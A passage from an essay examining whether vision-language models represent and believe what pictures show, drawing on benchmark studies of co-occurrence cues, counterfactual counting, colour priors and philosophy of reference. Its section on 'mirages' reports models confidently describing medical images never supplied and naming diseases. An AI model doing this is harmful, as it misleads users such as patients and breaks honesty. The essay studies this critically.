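Still, overall accuracy understates how much the companions matter. On our 1,000 invented pictures, a model with Qwen3.5's rates would be right about 97 per cent of the time, but it would miss 14 per cent of the dogs without kennels, compared with 3 per cent of the dogs with them. Newer models can also be misled more often than older ones. On photographs from ImageNet, another large collection, Qwen3.5 wrongly answered "yes" 18.8 per cent of the time when only the companion was there, compared with 12.1 per cent for the older Qwen2-VL.

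Hosseini and colleagues also tried completely black pictures. In 5.5 per cent of these cases, Qwen2-VL's answer was that the object was present. A black picture shows neither the object nor its usual surroundings, so the question alone must sometimes be enough to produce that answer. The image encoder also contributes to the problem, along with the language model. When the team trained simple classifiers directly on an encoder's vectors, the classifiers also did worse, by about 6 points on average, if the things that usually appear with the object were missing.

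Editing a photograph comes closer to the "do" in the formula, because most of the picture stays the same. Xu and colleagues took 757 photographs and used an image generator to replace one object with something that rarely appears in that setting, which gave 1,387 edited pictures. In one example, skis lie under a bear's paw. The team then asked nine models about an object that had been left in place. The models recognised it less often after the edit, but the drop was only 1.8 to 8.1 points. They failed to report the unexpected new object in 6.8 to 29.3 per cent of cases. The team discarded poor pictures by hand, but some of these failures may still have occurred because the image generator drew the new object badly.

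Models did worse in the experiment closest to erasing the dog. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, edited 1,595 pictures to remove one of two things that usually occur together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and asked twelve questions about each picture. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger version of the model in the table, answered 48.0 per cent correctly, and Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5 per cent correctly. Both models scored lower when asked to reason step by step.

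But many of these questions are leading. One is about what material the wheels are made of, and "There are no wheels" is the last of its four options. Another begins with a reminder that skateboards typically have four wheels. So a model might answer wrongly because it goes along with the question, as people sometimes do with a misleading lawyer. Zhou and colleagues tested only openly available models, so we can't tell from their results how the leading commercial ones would do.

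### When a kennel is good evidence

Accidental cues can be hard to foresee. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for them among GPT-4o's wrong answers to 11,225 of 55,911 questions about pictures. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out mistakes that a misleading feature might explain. The team then generated pictures with and without each feature, and kept only the cases where the feature lowered some model's accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. This left 124 cues. For example, a person holding an umbrella can lead a model to say that it is raining when the picture shows sunshine.

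On the original 124 pictures, the best of 15 models scored 37.9 per cent, slightly below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64 and 85 per cent on ordinary questions. The low scores show that many models share these weaknesses, but they don't measure how common the weaknesses are, because the team chose pictures that had fooled a model.

The team then fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures containing some of the cues. Its accuracy on cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, so what it learned generalised beyond the training cues. But its overall performance fell by 14 per cent, and Yang and colleagues conclude that models owe part of their ordinary success to such shortcuts.

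This is less damning than it sounds, because a kennel is evidence of a dog. Half of our 1,000 pictures show a dog, but 90% of those with a kennel do. Someone who glimpses a dark shape at dusk should be more inclined to think it is a dog if it is beside a kennel than if it is beside a letterbox. Ignoring such evidence would make their beliefs less accurate.

If a model weighs its evidence well, the kennel should have a large effect in poor light and almost none in good light. Suppose the kennel is in full daylight and obviously empty, and that a picture like this is 1,000 times likelier if there is no dog than if there is one. The 9 to 1 odds of a dog then become 9 to 1,000, a probability of just under 1 per cent. Without the kennel the probability would be lower still, so the kennel can raise it by less than one percentage point.

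Seen this way, relying on an accidental cue is a fault when the cue outweighs clear evidence in the picture. Hosseini and colleagues' averages combine clear and poor views, so part of the companion's effect in their table may be reasonable, but this doesn't excuse the mistake about the umbrella in the sunshine.

### How a mistake is possible

Measurements show that, for most everyday objects, the models' words depend far more on the object itself than on the things that appear with it, so the link isn't only a correlation. But this dependence isn't enough to make a model's state about the object. A fever depends on an infection, yet it isn't a statement about the infection and can't be false. We still need to know what makes a state of the model about dogs, for example.

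Fred Dretske started from the idea that a state is about what it reliably indicates, as smoke indicates fire. This idea leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose a state inside a model occurs whenever the picture shows a dog, but also when it shows an empty kennel with a dark doorway. The state then reliably indicates that the picture shows a dog or a dark kennel. If the state means what it reliably indicates, it means "dog or dark kennel", so it is true even when the picture contains no dog. By the same reasoning, every apparent mistake would be a correct report of something more complicated.

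Dretske answered that a state means whatever it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong because its function is to indicate how much fuel there is. This helps only if we can say what the function is, which can be hard, as the bacteria show. If someone uses a bar magnet to steer them into oxygen-rich water, their internal magnets fail to indicate safe water but still indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Either could be described as their function, because in the bacteria's natural surroundings the magnets indicated safe water by indicating the field's direction.

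Training data can settle what a state in a vision-language model has the function of indicating, a question that remained open for the bacteria. As noted earlier, training favours recognising dogs when the data includes empty kennels, and this gives us a reason to say that the resulting state has the function of indicating dogs. If dogs and kennels had always appeared together in the data, there might be no fact about whether the model was making a mistake if it later said "dog" when shown an empty kennel.

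The training text makes the model's function ambiguous in another way. The loss compares the model's words with a caption, not with the thing pictured. If the caption writers had called cardboard dogs "dogs", training would have rewarded the model for doing the same. So the model's function might be to indicate what people would write under a picture, which usually, but not always, matches what the picture shows.

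### The vector grounding problem

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) takes up this question for language models. It starts from an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary could look up any string of characters but would find only more characters, and it seems they could go on like this forever without learning what any of them stood for. A language model computes with vectors instead of characters, but it seems to have the same problem. How, then, could its vectors be about anything in the world, except in the sense that we read a meaning into its output?

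They distinguish several things that people call grounding and argue that only one of them, a connection between a representation and the thing it refers to, explains reference without relying on yet another representation. Connecting the word "dog" to a visual representation of dogs isn't enough, because we would still have to explain what makes the visual representation refer to dogs. On the view they draw from the philosophy of cognitive science, a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the state because of this information, and the state has the function of carrying it. A state gets this function from its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce, and training can give functions to a network's states in a similar way.

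Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even a model trained only on text can meet these conditions. Like Cappelen and Dever, they hold that text carries second-hand information about the world. Shanahan allows such a connection in another footnote, but calls it indirect and parasitic on the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that it is indirect, but point out that much of our own knowledge is too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their words still refer to it without the help of an interpreter.

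It is harder to show that a model's internal states have the function of tracking the world, and not just of predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that some do. One is based on fine-tuning that rewards factual accuracy. The other is that tracking the world is sometimes the most efficient way to predict the text. Their example is a small network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that tracked which player held each square, and when researchers altered these states, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière are cautious about extending this beyond limited domains, because ordinary text doesn't follow fixed rules as a game record does.

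### Do pictures help?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to things in the world. Pictures aren't necessary if a text-only model can refer in the ways just described. To show that pictures aren't sufficient, they consider CLIP, the scoring model trained to match pictures with captions. They see no clear pressure in this training for CLIP to track anything in the world beyond what the matching requires. They also consider designs like Flamingo, in which engineers attach an image encoder to a finished language model and leave the language model's weights unchanged. In their view, such a system inherits whatever reference the language model already had, and the encoder only links one set of vectors to another.

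The case against CLIP seems too quick. A photograph of a dog matches its caption because somebody photographed a dog and somebody described it. Tracking dogs is therefore a good way to match pictures with captions, just as tracking the board is a good way to predict Othello moves. If prediction can give a state the function of tracking something in the world, matching probably can too. CLIP might instead have learned a simpler solution that relies on cues such as kennels and lawns, but finding out would take experiments like those above, because the training objective alone doesn't settle it. Many newer models also differ from Flamingo. The Qwen Team trained all the parts of Qwen3-VL together for most of its training, so training on pictures changed the language model's own states.

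Their more modest conclusion holds up better. Adding a camera or an encoder does not by itself make a system's words refer to anything. Whether they refer depends on what training selected the internal states for, and pictures matter because they can make that selection stricter. A text-only model can learn from books that kennels and dogs are different things, but training on books never penalises it for mistaking a particular empty kennel for a dog.

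Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd consequence of the appeal to history. Suppose a computer fills an untrained network with random weights that happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The two networks would give the same answers to every question, and erasing the dog would change their answers in the same way. But on this theory the untrained network's states would refer to nothing, because no training had given them a function. Anybody who finds this unbelievable has a reason to doubt that reference depends on history. Shanahan would probably doubt it too, since he thinks the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that produced it. Although the coincidence will never happen, it shows that the erasing test measures what a word depends on, and that a further argument is needed to establish what the word is about.

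### Similar maps from words and pictures

If language models learn about the world at second hand, what they learn should have something in common with what a network learns from pictures alone. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested this with 14 vision models and 14 language models. For each concept, such as a kind of tree, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs of it. They also averaged a language model's vectors for its name in sentences from Wikipedia. This gave them two sets of points, one from pictures and one from words, and they looked for the rotation Ω that brings the picture points A as close as possible to the word points B:

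minimise ‖ΩA − B‖, subject to ΩᵀΩ = I

The condition on the right means that Ω can rotate or mirror the points but cannot change the distances or angles among them. The fit can therefore be good only if the two sets already have similar shapes, with dogs close to wolves and far from fountains in both.

The team found the rotation using 70 per cent of the concepts and tested it on the rest. For the best pairs of models, the correct name was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 words for about 64 per cent of the concepts. Chance would give about 0.15 per cent, and matching words to pictures by word length and frequency gave 0.6 per cent. Larger language models generally did better. Li and colleagues argue that since the two kinds of model learned from separate data, only the world could have made them alike.

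Several details weaken this conclusion. The best results came from vision models trained to sort photographs into human-labelled categories, so some of the similarity may come from how people categorise things. Models trained only to fill in missing parts of pictures did worst, though still far better than chance. Looking for a match among a hundred neighbours is also a lenient test. For photographs of a royal palm, the nearest words included "palm tree" but also "palais" and "palazzo", which resemble "palm" only in spelling. Finally, all the models tested are now old.

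Even a perfect match would not determine what the words refer to. An unlabeled street plan might fit two towns that the same planner laid out, and we would need to know where the plan came from or how somebody uses it to say which town it shows. Li and colleagues needed several hundred or more known pairs of pictures and names to find the rotation. The similarity still helps explain why engineers can connect a vision encoder to an already trained language model with a small network, and why the combined model can produce sensible text about photographs.

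The shared structure is also general knowledge about how dogs resemble wolves and differ from fountains. It doesn't include information about whether a user's photograph contains a dog. For that, the model needs a state that varies with the picture.

### Content is not yet belief

If a model does have such a state, and its training gave that state the function of indicating dogs, then the state has content and can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière are careful to claim no more than this. Some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, and they misrepresent when an optical illusion makes us see an edge that isn't there, but nobody thinks these neurons know or believe anything about edges.

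A model can have states with content without believing that content. Somebody uploads the photograph of the dog and asks, "Is there a cat in this picture?", and the model correctly answers "No". It had to process the word "cat" to answer, so if its states have content at all, some of them were about cats. It would still be absurd to conclude that the model believed there was a cat. The same content can occur in a question, a denial, a supposition or a story, and a system believes that content only if it treats it as true.

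In the dog example, to treat the content as true, the model would at least have to rely on it in its other answers about the picture and give it up if a closer view showed that the dog was made of plaster. It would also have to hold on to what the picture clearly shows even when that conflicts with its general knowledge, as when the dog has five legs.

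## When a picture contradicts what is usual, which does the model report?

Suppose someone shows a model the photograph of the five-legged dog and asks how many legs the dog has, and the model answers "four". This mistake could have several causes. The encoder may have lost the extra leg, so that the language model's input contains no evidence that this dog differs from an ordinary one. Or the model may have formed a definite but false reading of the picture, like a person who glances at it and misses the leg. Or the model may have given the usual answer to questions about dogs' legs, without any state in the network representing how many legs this dog has. In that case the model has asserted something without believing it.

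For a picture of an ordinary dog, all of these routes give the answer "four". To tell them apart, researchers need pictures that contradict what the model has learned is usually true.

### Parrots with four legs

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of such pictures. They had an image generator produce a realistic picture of something familiar and then change the number of one of its parts, leaving the rest alone. A parrot got four legs, a car six wheels, and a cottage three chimneys. People checked every picture, and the generator redid the unclear ones. They then asked models questions such as "How many legs does this parrot have?", with four numbers to choose from, including the usual count and the count in the picture.

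The team tested 16 models with reasoning switched off: fourteen open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, plus OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The models averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent.

When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual count 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on altered ones. The best open model, Gemma-4-31B, got 64.6 per cent of the altered pictures right.

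Models gave the usual count for 64 to 67 per cent of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. This makes sense if the answer starts from the usual count, because an extra leg is visible evidence against that count, while a missing leg leaves only background. Weak counting also contributed to the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69 per cent when the correct answer was two, but 20 per cent when it was seven or more.

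When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the word "parrot" in the question with "animal", the results hardly changed. The expectation of two legs must therefore come from the picture. To answer "two" about a four-legged parrot, the model has to recognise the parrot, so its answer depends on the picture, but on the features that identify the bird rather than the number of legs shown.

### Weakening the expectation

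The team tried several ways of getting the models to rely more on the legs and less on recognising the parrot. They blurred everything except the counted parts, which made the animal harder to recognise. They warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to "count only what you actually see". They let four of the models write out their reasoning first. Finally, they directly strengthened the networks' internal attention to the counted parts. The table shows the average changes on altered pictures, in percentage points.

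| Change | Models | Correct answers | Answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything else | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn about altered images | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Allow reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen attention | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The attention experiment changes how much weight the model gives to the legs in the picture. Each layer of the network runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. A head gives every vector in the sequence a score z, and the vector's weight is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the vectors. Adding log α to the scores of the vectors that cover the legs multiplies their weights by α before all the weights are rescaled to add up to one. With α = 3, legs that had 4 per cent of a head's attention would get about 11 per cent.

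Alzahrani and colleagues found that the parts to be counted received 35 per cent more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. Strengthening this attention also corrected some answers, so they concluded that the models have part of the evidence needed to answer correctly but underuse it.

That is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it seems to. The team chose the best of twelve settings for each model, so the gains are an upper bound. They also located the legs using boxes that people had drawn, and a box around the legs is itself useful information. None of the four changes came close to removing the errors.

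### Would a sensible viewer say "two"?

These mistakes may be reasonable. Four-legged parrots are so rare that someone with a poor view of a parrot should assume it has two legs, just as someone who sees a kennel has good reason to expect a dog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one parrot picture in 10,000 shows four legs, and that what the viewer sees is 100 times more likely if the parrot has four legs than if it has two. The odds of four legs are then about 1 to 100, so "two" is the sensible answer.

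But if the viewer takes the warning to mean that one parrot in ten has four legs, the same view makes the probability of four legs about 92 per cent. With the warning, the models' accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8 per cent. Either their view of the legs is much worse than in this example and they lack evidence, or they failed to revise an expectation after being told that it might not hold, which Shanahan requires believers to be able to do.

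The warning to "count only what you actually see" also rules out the explanation that a model took the question to be about parrots in general, or about a real bird behind the edited picture.

### How much better are people?

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. Each human answer is a majority vote of 25 people. If each person were right only 70 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would still be right about 98 per cent of the time. The team also screened participants with a trial of ten pictures, six of them altered, including a dog with two tails and a cat with three legs. The participants therefore had practice with altered pictures before the real test, while the models had none.

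People do see what they expect. Most writers have read past a missing word in their own draft several times because they knew what the sentence was supposed to say. The models have similar trouble with missing legs. But if somebody points to the sentence and asks whether the word is there, the writer usually sees that it isn't, and *CounterCount* uses direct questions about the part that changed. Even a person who was right only 70 per cent of the time would be well ahead of the average model.

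A person who overlooks the fifth leg and says "four" has an ordinary false belief, so we can't conclude that a model has no beliefs just because its expectations sometimes lead it to misreport a picture. It would be unusual, though, for a person to keep saying "four" after a warning, with the legs in plain view and time to count them.

### The blue strawberry

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to have found the opposite. It tested five open models with between 3 and 10 billion parameters: two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL and PaliGemma, and one of LLaVA-NeXT. The researchers showed the models 469 pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked one question about the picture ("What color is this strawberry here?") and one about strawberries in general ("What color is a strawberry usually?").

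All five models answered the general question correctly more than 91 per cent of the time when the picture showed the usual colour, but only 17.7 to 55.7 per cent of the time when it showed the wrong one. For example, they often said "blue" when asked what colour strawberries usually are. In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model made this mistake less often.

The team then looked for the parts of the network that produce "red" when a model does answer the general question correctly. They ran each model on the same picture with each of the two questions, copied the output of a single attention head from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer moved. Let D be the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". Suppose that D is 4 with the general question and −6 with the question about the picture, and that copying one head from the picture run into the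 general run brings D down from 4 to 1. The head's restoration score is then:

R = (D after copying − D before) / (D in the other run − D before) = (1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.3

A head with a score of 1 would account for the whole difference between the two runs. Most heads scored close to 0, and only 2.5 to 4.8 per cent stood out, mainly in the second half of the network. Some of these worked against the switch between answers. The team disabled all the heads that promoted it by setting their outputs to zero at the point where the model produces its answer. Between 68 and 96 per cent of the answers based on expectation then flipped, for example from "red" to "blue". Only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers to the question about the picture changed.

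Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report what the picture shows by default, and that a small set of heads has to override this default for a model to report what is usual. A more modest reading is that the heads only pass on the effect of the word "usually", since the two runs differed only in the question. On this reading, a model without these heads would answer as if asked about the picture.

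The team acknowledge this possibility and checked it by keeping the question the same and changing the picture. Disabling the heads they found this way flipped between 1.8 and 40.6 per cent of the picture-based answers, so the contrast is less extreme than the main result suggests. The main percentages also cover only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions as expected. For the smallest Qwen model, that is at most 83 of the 469. In a small further test with other oddities, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, the same asymmetry appeared but was weaker.

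A model that answers "blue" to the general question probably doesn't believe that strawberries are usually blue, because it says "red" when the picture shows a red one. A belief about strawberries in general shouldn't change with every picture. It is more natural to say that the model has answered a question about the picture instead. The state behind its answer represents the picture correctly, but the answer itself is a false claim about strawberries and doesn't express a settled view of them.

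### Why colour and counting may come apart

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they found different mistakes. Alzahrani and colleagues asked about the picture, and the models often gave the usual answer instead. Lietzow and colleagues asked what colour an object usually is, and the models often gave the colour in the picture. When Lietzow and colleagues asked about the picture, the models were right at least 86 per cent of the time, even when the object was the wrong colour. It is unclear why small models report a blue strawberry fairly reliably when larger and newer ones miss a parrot's extra legs.

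Neither team tested an explanation, so this one is conjecture. The blue covers the whole strawberry, so nearly every patch of it shows the colour, and averaging neighbouring patches preserves it. A patch that contains a leg, by contrast, looks much the same whether the parrot has two legs or four. To count the legs, the model has to separate thin shapes, identify which belong to the bird, and add them up. Answering "two" whenever the picture shows a parrot avoids these steps and is almost always right in training. Ignoring colour would be a much worse strategy, because cars, shirts and front doors come in many colours.

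This account predicts a difference of degree, and models do sometimes misreport colour too. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked for the colour of recoloured animals in pictures. A version of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters got at least 15 per cent of these pictures wrong at first, since changing the prompt later raised its accuracy by 15.3 percentage points.

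### Worked examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues changed the prompt by putting worked examples before the question. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, for instance, they might show the model a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the question and the correct answer. They used up to 32 examples, balanced so that each answer appeared equally often, and did not change the model's weights. The tasks covered the colours of animals, the number of legs they had, the shapes of traffic signs, the directions in which objects faced, and the objects' positions relative to each other.

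With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 points of accuracy on altered pictures, and the 32-billion version gained 15.1. On ordinary pictures, their accuracy changed by only +2.9 and −1.6 points. This suggests the examples did more than teach the models how to format an answer, which should have helped on both kinds of picture. Models of about 30 billion parameters from four other families were also tested, and all improved on ordinary and altered pictures combined.

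Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that a model has more than one way of reaching an answer, and that examples change which one it uses. With two ways, recalling and counting, their idea becomes:

P(correct) = P(recall) × P(correct | recall) + P(count) × P(correct | count)

Suppose a model recalls the usual number of legs half the time and counts the legs in the picture the other half, and that its counts are right 80 per cent of the time. For a three-legged peacock, recall is always wrong, so the model is right 40 per cent of the time. If examples make it count 90 per cent of the time, its accuracy rises to 72 per cent. For an ordinary peacock, recall is always right, so the same change lowers accuracy from 90 to 82 per cent.

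The leg-counting results follow this pattern. Accuracy on altered animals rose by 32.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model and 29.4 points in the largest model, while accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 7.0 and 6.3 points. Apparently, the models had earlier been getting some ordinary animals right without counting their legs.

The formula also implies that examples can't help much when the model is bad at counting. Wang and colleagues tested this with groups of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where a model has no expectation about how many there should be. Examples didn't reliably help, and for some numbers of shapes they lowered accuracy. They also helped less with animals that had four or five legs, and models with 4 or 8 billion parameters gained less than the large ones.

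In another experiment, which used no examples, the team identified the image vectors that a decoding method translated as, say, "peacock", and blocked the model from using them when it answered. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs, on ordinary and altered pictures together, rose from 40.9 to 58.8 per cent. Blocking the same number of other vectors helped less. These results agree with the blurring experiment in *CounterCount*, where answers also improved when the animal became harder to recognise.

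In many of these errors, then, the model already had the evidence it needed to answer correctly, since the picture and the weights were the same with and without the examples. It is harder to decide whether the original wrong answer expressed a false belief or no belief at all. Recall can produce a belief about an individual. Someone who sees only a dog's head above a fence believes that the dog has four legs without having counted them. A model that merely recalls that peacocks have two legs could likewise have a belief about this peacock. Unlike the person at the fence, though, the models often stay with the recalled number when the legs are in full view.

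### Pictures that nobody supplied

Models can also answer from expectation when there is no picture. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose a picture, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to models without attaching one. The models were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average, they described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time. The team call these descriptions mirages. With extra instructions of a kind common in tests of these models, most produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

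The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It named diseases more often than it reported normal findings. If a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload, a model that behaves like this might report a melanoma. All the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing that a picture is missing. Among those tested, though, newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones.

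Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures from six standard tests. Four models kept, on average, 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with pictures. This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. For example, on a test of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, a model that scored 70 per cent with the scans could score about 50 per cent by tossing a coin, and so keep 71 per cent of its accuracy.

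The models made some use of pictures when they had them. The team discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without a picture. On the remaining questions in one test of university-level subjects, the same models were right 67 to 73 per cent of the time when they had the pictures. On a microscopy test, they were right 15 to 23 per cent of the time, about what one would expect from guessing among five options. How much a model's answers depend on the picture therefore varies a great deal between subjects.

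The team then compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 questions whose pictures were missing. In one, they sent only the question, and the model answered as if it had the picture. In the other, they told it the picture was missing and asked for its best guess. The model was less accurate on all three tests when told to guess. On the university-level test, it did better in 23 of 30 subjects when it answered as if it had the picture, and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering this way draws on hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. This is possible, but they made the comparison with only one model, and an instruction to guess may change its answers in other ways, such as by making it more cautious.

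Evidence is clearly lacking here. The question is whether the model falsely believes that it has a picture. If it does, its other answers should fit that belief. For example, it should say "yes" when asked whether a picture came with the message. If it says "no" but then describes an X-ray when the next question presupposes one, the description is hard to see as expressing a belief about an X-ray.

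A radiologist who was emailed a question about a scan that wasn't attached would normally write back and ask for it. But a medical student whose exam paper was missing a figure might write, "The X-ray shows a fracture of the left clavicle", because a blank answer scores nothing. The student would be asserting something without believing it. A model could come to do the same without intending to bluff. Asadi and colleagues point out that training on pictures with questions and answers rewards the right words, whether they come from the picture or from the question.

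### Signs of a mirage inside the network

A model that can answer a question without its picture might sometimes give the same answer when it has the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They ran each question with and without its picture. They labelled the answer given with the picture as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as not mirage-like if the model responded without the picture that it couldn't tell.

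Small changes of wording could tip a model from one behaviour to the other. The team therefore had another model rephrase each question four times, and collected pairs with the same picture and almost the same question but different labels. They then trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes an internal vector h and computes:

P(mirage-like) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On the pairs from all the tests combined, this probe was right 72 per cent of the time for Ovis and 61 per cent for Qwen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe that used the difference between the two vectors in a pair reached 92 and 77 per cent. A classifier that used only the text of the answers did worse than these paired probes, so their accuracy probably doesn't come from wording alone.

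Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. A model may answer from the wording of the question without using visual information, or it may build a false internal picture and answer from that. The difference would matter to a representationalist, because only the second case involves a state that misrepresents something. A false internal picture of a lung nodule, for example, misrepresents the scan, and it could be part of a false belief if the rest of the network relied on it.

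Ben-Levi and colleagues' results don't yet establish that false internal pictures exist. A model may give the same answer with and without a picture because the picture confirms what it would have guessed, as a picture of an ordinary four-legged dog would. So the label "mirage-like" doesn't prove that the picture made no difference. The probe can distinguish two groups of internal states, but it doesn't show what either group represents. To find a false picture of a nodule, researchers would have to identify a state that represents the nodule, remove it, and check whether the answer still mentions the nodule. The paper leaves such causal tests to future work.

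## Can a model with fixed weights check a claim against a picture and correct itself?

A model that describes an X-ray nobody sent has nothing to check its words against. Usually, though, the user does attach a picture, which stays in the model's input while the model writes. Even then, Shanahan worried that a picture may be a poor substitute for the world when we want to test a claim, and that a model whose weights stay the same may be unable to change its mind. The word "frozen" tends to conflate these two worries.

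### What a picture can settle

A clear picture settles claims about what it shows, such as "The dog in the picture has five legs". The picture is itself part of the world that the user and the system share, rather than a stand-in for something else, so both can check it if they disagree about the number of legs. For this narrow class of claims, the picture provides the external standard that Shanahan asked for.

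If the claim is about the dog that stood in front of the camera, the picture is only evidence, and other evidence can outweigh it. Somebody may have staged the scene, edited the file or generated the whole picture. Suppose one dog in a million has five legs, and somebody has added a leg to one dog photograph in 10,000 (both figures are invented). Among photographs that show a five-legged dog, the edited ones outnumber the unedited ones by about 100 to 1. A sensible viewer will conclude that the dog had four legs, although the picture shows five.

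We can usually learn little about the world at large from a single photograph. One exception is a genuine photograph of a black swan, which refutes the claim that all swans are white. Another is a picture of a map, from which we can learn that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but the map is testimony. We trust the people who drew it, and they could have told us the same thing in a typed sentence. Shanahan's BOT would learn little from seeing the map that it couldn't have learned from text.

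### Believing what photographs show

People often form beliefs from photographs of places they will never visit. A man who sees a newspaper photograph of a flooded street believes the street is flooded without going there to check. If a picture is enough for him to believe this, we need to say what he has that a model lacks.

A man who sees a photograph of a flooded street in the newspaper knows where the photograph came from, and he would change his mind if the newspaper withdrew it. He has also spent his life comparing pictures with the things they show, and has seen that his own kitchen looks much larger in the estate agent's photograph. If the flood mattered to him, he could ring somebody who lives on the street.

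A model can get some of the knowledge needed to judge a photograph indirectly. Its training text includes a great deal about lenses, staging and forgery, and the user can tell it who took the photograph. A system with image search can also look for other pictures of the same place. Without search, a model can judge where a particular file came from only by the pixels and words in its input. If the same file arrives once from a news agency and once from a prankster, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases, the model must treat them alike. A person who saw the file without a caption would have the same problem at first, but could ask where it came from and investigate the answer.

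The man's advantage therefore comes mostly from having other ways to learn about the scene, and less from how he reads the photograph. So engineers can partly reproduce it by adding tools, and it matters only for claims that go beyond the picture.

### Changing an answer without changing the weights

Fixed weights give a model a fixed rule for turning inputs into probabilities. If θ stands for the weights and e for a user's remark that the dog is made of plaster, the model's probabilities before and after the remark are:

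P_θ(answer | picture, question) and P_θ(answer | picture, question, e)

A model with fixed weights can produce very different probabilities when the prompt changes. For example, adding worked examples to the prompt improved models' answers about three-legged peacocks.

A standard account of ideal updating has the same form. According to the Bayesian rule of conditionalisation, someone who learns e should adopt, as her new confidence in a claim h, the confidence she previously had in h on the supposition that e is true:

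P_new(h) = P_old(h | e)

When a person who follows this rule learns e, she applies the view she already had of how strongly e supports h. So a person can change her mind while her way of responding to evidence stays fixed. A model may respond to evidence badly, and it assigns probabilities to wordings rather than to claims about dogs, but a model with changing weights could have the same faults.

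An ideal Bayesian keeps the evidence she learns and uses it in every later judgement. A frozen model without a stored memory loses a user's remark when the conversation ends, and Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that no other user benefits from it. This deficiency is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn.

### A woman who cannot form new memories

We can test whether a belief has to leave a permanent trace by imagining a woman who can't form new long-term memories. She sees a plaster dog in a friend's garden and calls to it. When it doesn't move, she touches it, laughs and stops calling. She now believes that it is plaster. Half an hour later she calls to it again. The natural description is that she believed it was plaster and then forgot, so a belief doesn't have to leave a permanent trace.

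This removes one objection to ascribing beliefs to a frozen model, but the two cases differ in important ways. The plaster dog stays in the garden, so the woman can find out again what it is made of by touching it, whereas the model needs somebody to supply the information again. She also has older beliefs, formed when evidence could still change her permanently. Training changed the model's weights too, but mostly to match captions and other text. Engineers can also change the weights after checking a model's claims.

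Unlike the woman, the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. In one, a user has explained that the dog is plaster, while in another the model is suggesting what to feed it. If we say "the model believes the dog is plaster", we attribute to the weights something that is present in only one conversation. The comparison with the woman supports, at most, short-lived beliefs that belong to the system in a particular conversation.

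Engineers can store a correction outside a model's fixed weights. Reynolds mentions project notes and saved conversation states, which carry the correction into later sessions that load them. If the correction isn't available when the model needs it, the model can make the same mistake again.

### Five conditions for correcting a mistake

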